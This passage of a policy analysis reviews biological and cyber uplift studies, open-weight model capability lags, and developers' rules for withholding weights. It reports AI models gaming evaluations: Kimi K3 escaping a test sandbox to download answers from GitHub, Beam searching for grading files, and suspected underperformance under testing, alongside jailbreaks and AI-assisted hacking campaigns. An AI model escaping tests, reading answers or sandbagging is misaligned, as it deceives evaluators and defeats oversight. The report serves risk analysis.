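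Participants had to work out how to do five tasks without a teacher or a written procedure. The tasks, which included pipetting accurately and growing cells, together represented the work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Of the 77 people with access to AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though mostly by margins that chance could explain. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

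Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, an estimated 28% would succeed with a language model as well, with an interval from 15% to 52%.

The trial therefore makes a tenfold gain on these tasks very unlikely for those users and those models. The results are also consistent with the models more than doubling success or slightly reducing it. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds only 36% of the time.

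The study left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate steps. Most sessions took place before GPT-5 was available. The team cautions against using the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### Why novices did so much better on a screen

Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave models of the same generation to novices who only had to answer questions or do design tasks on a computer. With models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They outscored experts, who had the internet but no models, on three of the four tests that both groups took. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them, who had no science background, did the written and multiple-choice questions. Models working alone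 often beat the novices who were using them, so a more skilful user could presumably have got more help.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only through practice. This is consistent with one finding from the laboratory trial, that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

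Incorrect advice from the models may also explain part of the gap. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which analyzed the participants' transcripts for SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. If incorrect advice held the novices back, the trial understates what someone could do with a current model, though only another laboratory trial could show by how much.

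Other SecureBio scientists argue that inexperience was never much of a safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) contend that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor, but hardly anyone in either group completed the core sequence. According to the Greek news site enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that the net effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk was relatively limited, but that specialised models for biological research could change this.

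### What open-weight models scored in 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is the fullest published comparison of open-weight models on these exams. It gives results on four sets of text questions for 13 models, including Beam, which the company was releasing. Each model answered every question three times.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Beam | Highest score |
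|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% (8th) | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% (8th) | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2026 edition | 107 | 21.1% | 52% (joint 3rd) | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% (1st) | 61% (Beam) |

The expert reference for the virology test is what experts scored on the same questions. For the other tests, it is a score that SecureBio says is higher than the typical expert's. All 13 models beat the reference on both the molecular biology and human pathogen tests.

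The virology scores matter most for the forecast. Kimi K3 scored 50.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52%, while Claude Opus 4 had scored about 35% when Anthropic decided that it needed stronger protections. The comparison is rough because Reflection AI used a newer edition of the test and left out the 172 questions that need images. But the large gap suggests that by the summer of 2026 the public could download models with at least as much virology knowledge as the one that had worried Anthropic a year earlier.

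Most of these models would also readily share that knowledge. On a separate set of 398 high-risk biological requests that a model should refuse, Beam, Meta's Muse Glimmer and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each refused more than 60%. The other ten each refused at most 36%.

Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty people without science degrees had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group's average was higher, 6.6 points against 0.4, but one participant who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of its total.

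The company's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift goes too far. The test had no comparison group working without a model, and the company acknowledged that 20 participants were too few for a statistically significant result. The many scores of zero suggest that a typical novice gets little usable help. But an attack takes only one unusually successful person, so the one participant's score of 56 deserves more attention than the median.

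### Why no single test works as a trigger

To withhold the weights of models that reach a dangerous level, developers need a test that shows when a model has reached it. Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological test that could still measure improvement in the best models, was accepted outside the company that devised it, and covered the whole path from an idea to an attack. They found none that met all three criteria. The VCT can still measure improvement and several companies use it, but it covers only one stage. Models have already reached the ceiling on an older set of written questions about planning. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole path, but other researchers cannot replicate them.

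An attacker has to succeed at every stage. If, to simplify, a novice has an 80% chance of finding the right information and a 2% chance of then doing the physical work, the overall chance is 1.6%. A model that supplies perfect information raises the overall chance only to 2%, while one that raises the chance of doing the physical work to 10% raises the overall chance to 8%. Exams mostly measure help with finding information. Anterola and colleagues warn, though, that laboratory automation and AI design tools are making the physical work easier.

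The trials with experts have not given a clear signal either. Users' scores rose 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, just below the twofold threshold Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The differences could be noise, since the trials were small, or newer models may detect that they are being tested and underperform. Reflection AI saw some sign of test awareness when Beam searched its test environment for files about the grading, though Beam found nothing useful.

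### "Not shown" and "cannot rule it out"

A developer can describe the same result as reassuring or worrying, depending on what it thinks needs proving. The laboratory trial's interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, where 1 means no effect. A developer that acts only on proof that models help would report that uplift was not shown, because the lower end is below 1. One that releases only on proof that models don't help much would look at the upper end, which rules out a threefold gain but not a twofold one, and nobody has agreed how large a gain should count as dangerous.

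Amazon's study shows how much a finding of uplift depends on the decision rule. Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts plan hypothetical attacks of four kinds, 139 of them biological. They required an improvement to be statistically significant and worth at least 10% of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model. The biological plans did not meet that requirement. Yet specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases, nearly double Amazon's 10% threshold for that measure. Amazon concludes that there is uplift only if a model exceeds every threshold, so the biological result did not count as uplift.

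Under Anthropic's April 2026 policy, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, a developer should make "a compelling argument that there is no significant increase" in the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. DeepSeek's policy also puts the burden of proof on the developer for its strongest models. By contrast, a company that acts only on proof of danger can benefit from running small trials, because they rarely prove anything.

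Open-weight developers also lose more by being cautious. A closed developer that wrongly suspects its model of being dangerous frustrates some biologists with unnecessary refusals, whereas an open-weight developer that makes the same mistake gives up the release. Even a sincere open-weight developer therefore has good reason to prefer "not shown".

This weakens a forecast that relies on a test finding a dangerous ability. In the 2025 results that most alarmed Anthropic and OpenAI, the tests had only failed to rule one out, and a developer with a different rule could have published the weights on the same evidence. Better trials would leave less room for interpretation, but they take time. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. At the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for 2026, open-weight developers could match a closed model before the results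 of a similar trial came out.

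## What cyber tests and real attacks showed

Cyber tests can come much closer to the real task than biological tests can. Evaluators can build a small computer network, tell a model to break into it and measure how far it gets, without harming anyone. Real attackers also leave traces on the computers they enter, which provides some evidence from outside the laboratory.

### Task length and simulated networks

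One common measure is the length of task that a model can complete on its own. Evaluators estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then see which tasks the model solves. Models usually succeed less often at longer tasks, so evaluators can work out the length at which a model succeeds, say, half the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that this length was doubling roughly every eight months for cyber tasks. Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. According to Digital Today, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes on a task that AISI thought would take an expert about 12 hours.

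The other measure is a cyber range, a simulated network where evaluators have arranged weaknesses into a chain of steps. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. A model's score is the number of steps it completes.

A range tests whether a model can carry out a long plan, which short exercises cannot. But AISI's ranges have no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing one shows only that a model can attack a small, badly protected network. A low score is also ambiguous, since a model may stop at step 11 because it lacks the skill to continue or because it lost track of a long task.

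### How far behind the open models were

In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the gap. AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, and looked for the closed models that had performed about as well.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally needed a specialist with more than ten years' practice. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

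In the second part, each model attacked The Last Ones ten times. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

That headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in cyber ability even at release. AISI gives its simulated-network tests less weight because it has fewer of them than short tasks. It also thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

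A lag in months can also mislead, because the gap in ability it represents depends on how fast the leading models are improving. If the length of task they can handle doubles every eight months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks 55% to 71% as long. If it doubles every four months, the same model can handle tasks only 30% to 50% as long. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever, from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it cautioned that its July result did not show whether open models would make similar jumps.

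The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, had found a wide gap in 2025. The best American model it tested solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, CAISI reported, and CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's model. By July 2026 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. But stronger closed models were already in use, as these scores from the same assessment show:

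| Model | Weights | Building exploits (ExploitBench) | Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

An exploit is code that turns a software flaw into a way of controlling the program. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scores how far the model gets with each. CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters for these tests to measure the models' full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help.

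Kimi K3 narrowed the gap a little. The two institutes tested it together before Moonshot released the weights, and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only closed models had done before. On ExploitBench, it never achieved full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

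### What the models refused

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, also tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible military or terrorist uses.

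CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. The two evaluations are compatible if the model's refusals depend mainly on how a request is worded, and a competent attacker has no reason to state a malicious purpose. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 complied with sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese models.

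CAISI treats these refusal rates as the best case because people who download GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals. Developers can also try to reduce a model's cyber abilities before release, so that fewer would be available to someone who removes the refusals.

### The Kimi K3 test incident

In August 2026 Kimi K3 got out of a cyber test and onto the internet. The test belonged to Frontier Security, an American company that had built it with Inspect, a testing framework from AISI (eSecurity Planet, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). Some accounts, including a summary attached to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), wrongly placed the escape in a British government testing environment.

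Frontier Security was testing how well Kimi K3 could defend systems and had mistakenly left some outgoing internet connections open. The Next Web (2026) reports that Kimi K3 found them, downloaded the test's answers from the code-sharing site GitHub and read the solution. The model did not hack any outside system. AISI pointed to the responsibilities of people who use Inspect.

The incident is therefore poor evidence of hacking skill, but it does show that the model would take a forbidden short cut when it found one. Yaron Singer, who runs Frontier Security, thought this suggested that Kimi K3 lacked the internal restraint of other models. That comparison is doubtful, since models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also broken out of tests that summer and entered other organisations' systems.

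### Attacks in the field

On 29 October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group linked to China, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used a DeepSeek model against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American semiconductor and defence organisations. The attacks took place within 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 of the targets, some of which it had identified with only moderate confidence. It confirmed further activity inside nine of them.

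The hackers used ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides the work among several AI agents. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A person directed the agents in Mandarin throughout.

The model's clearest contribution was speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that a person typing by hand enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX sometimes exceeded 1,500. The agents also pursued several routes into a network at once and changed course when one failed. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's assessment that this probably let one operator try more techniques on more targets than manual work would allow.

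Many of the extra commands may have achieved nothing, so the rise from 40 commands to 1,500 does not mean that successful attacks rose 37-fold. There is also no comparison group, as there would be in an uplift trial. Without the model, the campaign could have failed, or the same people could have broken into fewer places more slowly. The second possibility is more plausible for at least some of the targets, because Vapor Panda had been attacking governments and companies since 2021.

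Google's threat researchers were more sceptical. One of them, Rohit Nambiar, called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers and saw no evidence yet of attacks without a human in charge, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. If Nambiar is right about their skill, the model's contribution looks larger, because unsophisticated hackers would have been less likely to reach so many targets by themselves.

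It is also unclear how much the open weights mattered. DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service, and if the group used that, keeping the weights private would not have stopped it. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can work with models from OpenAI and Anthropic too. ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate.

Other evidence suggests that hackers choose DeepSeek for its price and its weak safeguards. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI, according to the Taiwanese research company TeamT5. Other causes may have contributed, since this is a before-and-after comparison. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving the stronger Kimi K3, which it believed was too expensive for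 hackers to run. AISI's costs fit this explanation. An attempt at The Last Ones that used the full allowance cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Hackers also use closed models, according to NDTV. The security company TeamT5 found that one group had used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's network. CyCraft, another security company, found that a seller of hacking software had consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Closed models make such misuse harder but do not prevent all of it.

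### The case for defenders

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. They have to find flaws to repair them, and take apart an intruder's code to investigate a break-in. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Defenders can also host an open-weight model privately and use it without sending confidential records to its developer.

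Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in is the strongest example. After closed models refused to help, its staff used an open model, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) identifies as GLM-5.2. OpenAI's attacking agents ran on closed models, so restricting open weights would not have prevented this breach and might have slowed the response.

The example shows that a closed model's filters can block honest users in an emergency, though a developer could fix this by giving verified defenders a version without the filters. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But a company has to get this access before an attack begins, and a small or foreign firm may never get it, whereas anyone can use open weights without approval.

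Attackers don't need approval either. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with the best closed models to fix flaws before others get similar abilities without safeguards. Four to seven months is enough to find a flaw and write a patch, but many organisations take longer to install one. The defenders' argument is therefore much stronger for well-staffed companies such as Hugging Face than for a hospital running old software.

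### How close open models came to the restricted ones

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it from general release because it could build complete exploits without human help. GPT-5.5 did about as well in AISI's tests, solving 71.4% of the hardest short tasks compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with filters. Both companies require users to register for access to their most cyber-capable models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

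GLM-5.3 came closest to this level. Z.ai trained it specifically to find software flaws and released the weights in August. A month later, Anthropic published a comparison by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that on ExploitBench GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple methods that failed against Claude.

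Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution was justified, but other evaluators also found a large improvement in GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

GLM-5.3 did much worse on longer operations. Irregular, a security company, gave it 13 scenarios that each required several dependent steps, and it completed three at least once. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests. In another test, the model had to find flaws in published code, and Irregular found that code recalled from memory had contributed to about 80% of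 the successful runs it examined. Tests built on known flaws may therefore overstate GLM-5.3's ability. Memory can't explain all of its success, though, because Anthropic's researchers used the model to find previously unreported flaws.

Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 lags closed models by six to seven months comes from an index that combines many cyber tests, as Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Counted back from its release, that lag puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, slightly before Mythos Preview. By this broader measure, it was within a few months of the restricted level but had not reached it. By September, though, the public could download a model about as good at building exploits for one browser as the one Anthropic had held back in April.

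## The developers' written rules for withholding weights

A result showing dangerous capabilities stops a release only if the developer has decided beforehand that it should. The developer's rule has to name the result that triggers it and the action that follows. How far anyone can rely on the rule depends on who applies it and whether people outside the company would notice a breach.

### Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

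When Patel pressed Zuckerberg in April 2024 to write down which findings would rule out a release, Zuckerberg did not commit to doing so. Ten months later Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework*, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The framework lists catastrophes Meta wanted to prevent and scenarios in which someone could use a model to cause them. If a model gave significant uplift towards one of these scenarios, but not enough to carry it out, Meta would rate it high risk and would not release it until mitigations had lowered the risk to moderate. If the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario, Meta would rate it critical and stop developing it.

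Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, so in practice this was a rule for withholding weights, which senior managers were to apply. Meta didn't tie the ratings to test scores, because it thought evaluation science could not yet supply definitive numbers. The biological trials of 2025 support that view, but the choice meant that outsiders could not tell from any published result whether a model had gone from moderate to high. The word "uniquely" also made the critical rating hard to reach, because a new model, however dangerous, would not uniquely enable the scenario if people could already get the same help from another model.

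The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI may deploy a model rated High in any of these areas only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

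This rule is much harder to satisfy for a downloadable model than for a hosted service. OpenAI could launch ChatGPT agent with a High rating because it could filter requests and monitor accounts. It can do neither for a model on someone else's machine, so until developers have protections that survive retraining, a High rating comes close to a ban on publishing weights. This did not affect gpt-oss, which OpenAI judged to be below High.

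The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. This works against a general stop, which depends on caution spreading between developers, because one developer's careless release could lead OpenAI to relax its own requirements.

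Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as it stood in 2025, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without mitigation. Before Google makes such a model widely available, its staff must write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and an internal governance body must accept it. The framework deals with weights mainly as something to protect from theft, because anyone who holds them can remove the safeguards. That would also be a reason not to publish them, but the framework leaves readers to infer this. The question has not been pressing, since Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models and keeps its flagship Gemini models closed.

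### How independent raters scored the frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall cannot be blamed on the immaturity of the field.

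Two of their criticisms bear directly on weights. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. A company can then decide a risk is acceptable after seeing how good the model is. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry, since each release makes the next look less exceptional.

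Oversight was weak too. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Many companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. Some had weakened earlier commitments without clearly justifying the change.

The scores rate whole frameworks, not just the parts about weights, and they measure written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. A company with a thin document and cautious managers could be safer than one with a detailed document and less cautious managers. The scores are still relevant to forecasts that relied on written rules. By late 2025, few of the rules were definite enough for an outsider to predict what a company would do.

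California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Because vague rules are harder to violate, the law may encourage developers to write them.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

Chinese developers had disclosed much less. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for such dangers, but that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce their findings. The consultancy SemiAnalysis later counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for 3.6% of them, or about 31, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

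On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks to its website. The next day, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the news site 观察者网, reported that the file was gone and described its contents partly from copies users had saved. The removal doesn't show that DeepSeek has dropped the policy, but people will find it harder to hold the company to a document it no longer displays.

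The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation here means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying a few decision-makers whose choices have major effects. Loss of control means people could no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a system.

In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in a given channel can reduce the risk enough. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out these steps in detail. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is also inclined to. The distinction is reassuring for a hosted model, but someone who downloads the weights can train the model to be inclined to deceive. DeepSeek judges the website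 and the weights separately because protections may reduce the risk enough in one but not the other.

DeepSeek then applies its three tiers to each area. An L1 model, which is below the strongest open-weight model, needs only an ordinary safety assessment. For an L2 model, which is at or above that level but below the frontier, the company must carry out a "red-line analysis" comparing the remaining risk with outcomes it regards as unacceptable. It must also apply its mitigations strictly, favouring those that still work after release, and consider releasing the model in stages. Its AI ethics committee must explicitly approve.

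For L3 releases, which are at or above the frontier, the red-line analysis must also find a sufficient margin of safety, which the company records internally. The committee must approve these releases as well, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability.

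The tiers apply to each area separately, so a model with an unremarkable overall ranking can still reach L3. The strictest tier reached in any area determines how the weights are handled, since a developer can't publish a model's biology capabilities while withholding its hacking capabilities. This is a sensible design for specialised models like GLM-5.3.

### What the comparison lets through

The tiers depend on how a model compares with other models. Only the red-line analysis assesses how much harm a model could do, and models in L1 never get that analysis. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, did worse than GLM-5.2 in both Reflection AI's virology test and AISI's hacking tests. If DeepSeek had used those results to assign its tier, V4 Pro would have been L1 in both areas, and the company could have published it after an ordinary assessment. Yet V4 Pro, though tested on a newer edition of the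 virology test, had scored far higher than Claude Opus 4, the model that led Anthropic to add stronger protections.

DeepSeek's own tests might have put V4 Pro in a higher tier, but the approaches still differ. Anthropic asked whether its model might help a novice make a weapon, while L1 depends on whether someone else has already published a better model. The L1 threshold therefore moves whenever another developer publishes one.

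The upper boundary is unclear in a different way. Suppose the frontier reference were Mythos Preview, and a DeepSeek model fell as narrowly short of it at building browser exploits as GLM-5.3 did. Under a strict reading, the model is below the frontier and so in L2. If the company treats scores that close as equal, the model is in L3 and needs the documented margin. The choice of reference matters as much, because a frontier defined by models that anyone can use is lower than one that includes restricted models, and more releases would reach it.

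### Who judges the safety margin

DeepSeek based its red lines on a framework that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The red lines cover five kinds of unacceptable outcome across the four areas. In the Bulgarian article's translation, DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. That is probably unavoidable while the tests are as poor as the biological ones. But it means "sufficient margin" has no agreed unit, and 程 lists quantifying it among the problems the whole industry still has to solve.

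Most of the people who judge the margin work for DeepSeek. The ethics committee has at least seven members, with a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. A committee like this can stop a release that the safety team considers reckless, but members from the product team may have worked on the model for months. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises once safety conflicts with commercial interests.

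Outsiders can check some of this. If AISI or CAISI found that a new open-weight DeepSeek model matched the best closed models at hacking, it would be clear that the L3 rule should have applied. That makes the comparison easier to police than Meta's "significant uplift". DeepSeek also promises to publish a document with each general-purpose model that confirms the assessment, summarises the results and gives reasons for the release, though outsiders would not see the internal record of the margin itself.

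However, these disclosures accompany releases, so a withheld model could go unnoticed. If DeepSeek published a weaker model than it could have, or published nothing for a year, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had refused approval, the managers wanted to sell access, or the training had gone badly. As of 4 December, DeepSeek had not named any model it was withholding under the policy.

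DeepSeek received a little outside scrutiny before the policy appeared. It commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of V4 Pro, and Concordia published the results on 25 November, according to 程. Concordia helped write the red lines, so it knows them well but is not the ideal judge of whether they are in the right place.

| Developer and version | Trigger | Required action | Who decides | Could an outsider tell? |
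|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario | No release until mitigations lower the risk | Senior managers | Hardly, since no score marks the line |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A High rating in a tracked area | Sufficient safeguards before deployment | Company leadership, on an internal group's advice | Partly, from the rating OpenAI announces |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A Critical Capability Level | Wide release only after an accepted safety case | An internal governance body | Partly, from published test results |
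| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Matching the frontier in any one risk area | No weights without a documented safety margin | A committee drawn mainly from its own staff | The tier roughly, the margin not at all |

### A lower threshold for open weights

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai proposed a stricter standard. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should set the threshold for malicious use at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for closed ones. To use invented numbers, if a closed model needed strong protections once it scored 60 on a test of dangerous ability, an open-weight developer might have to act at 45.

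The developers base their rules on the conditions under which people will use the model. The same ability is more likely to lead to harm when the weights are open, because there are no host's controls to reduce some of the risk.

Open weights also reach more kinds of people at once. Tse and colleagues divide them into ordinary users who copy published tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI developer. The cost of running and retraining the largest models limits what the first two groups can do with them directly. But the groups can help one another. A professional team can remove a model's refusals and publish the altered version, which an ordinary user then only has to download.

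For this reason they want developers to measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights through further training, instead of how the model behaves at release. They cite research in which a few steps of fine-tuning removed a model's refusals, and in which a model that still had its refusals wrote the harmful training examples itself. Other research suggests that the gap between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size, so a large model that looks safe at release may be more misleading than a small one.

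The remaining consideration, how much risk a society can absorb, can raise the threshold. A society can absorb more where computer systems are well defended and companies screen DNA orders, and open weights may themselves help defenders. Developers should weigh all the considerations together. Tse and colleagues then sort models into zones. Green models can be released in full. For yellow models, they recommend a restricted or gradual release, such as offering the model as a hosted service while evaluators study the weights. For red models, they recommend suspending release.

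Their best argument for caution in the yellow zone is that a mistaken release is permanent, whereas waiting a few months only delays users' access. That favours waiting whenever a few more months of testing could change the decision.

DeepSeek seems to have drawn on this work. Its list of the benefits of open weights closely follows the proposal's, including the point about not depending on any single point of failure. Exame also quotes the DeepSeek policy's view that the question is rarely whether to release, but through which channel and on what conditions, and Tse and colleagues make almost the same remark. DeepSeek's L2 partly meets the lower threshold, because extra scrutiny begins before a model reaches the frontier. L1 does not, since a model at that level could be well above any fixed danger level and still pass. The policy and the proposal also differ over loss of control, which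 Tse and colleagues leave out because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

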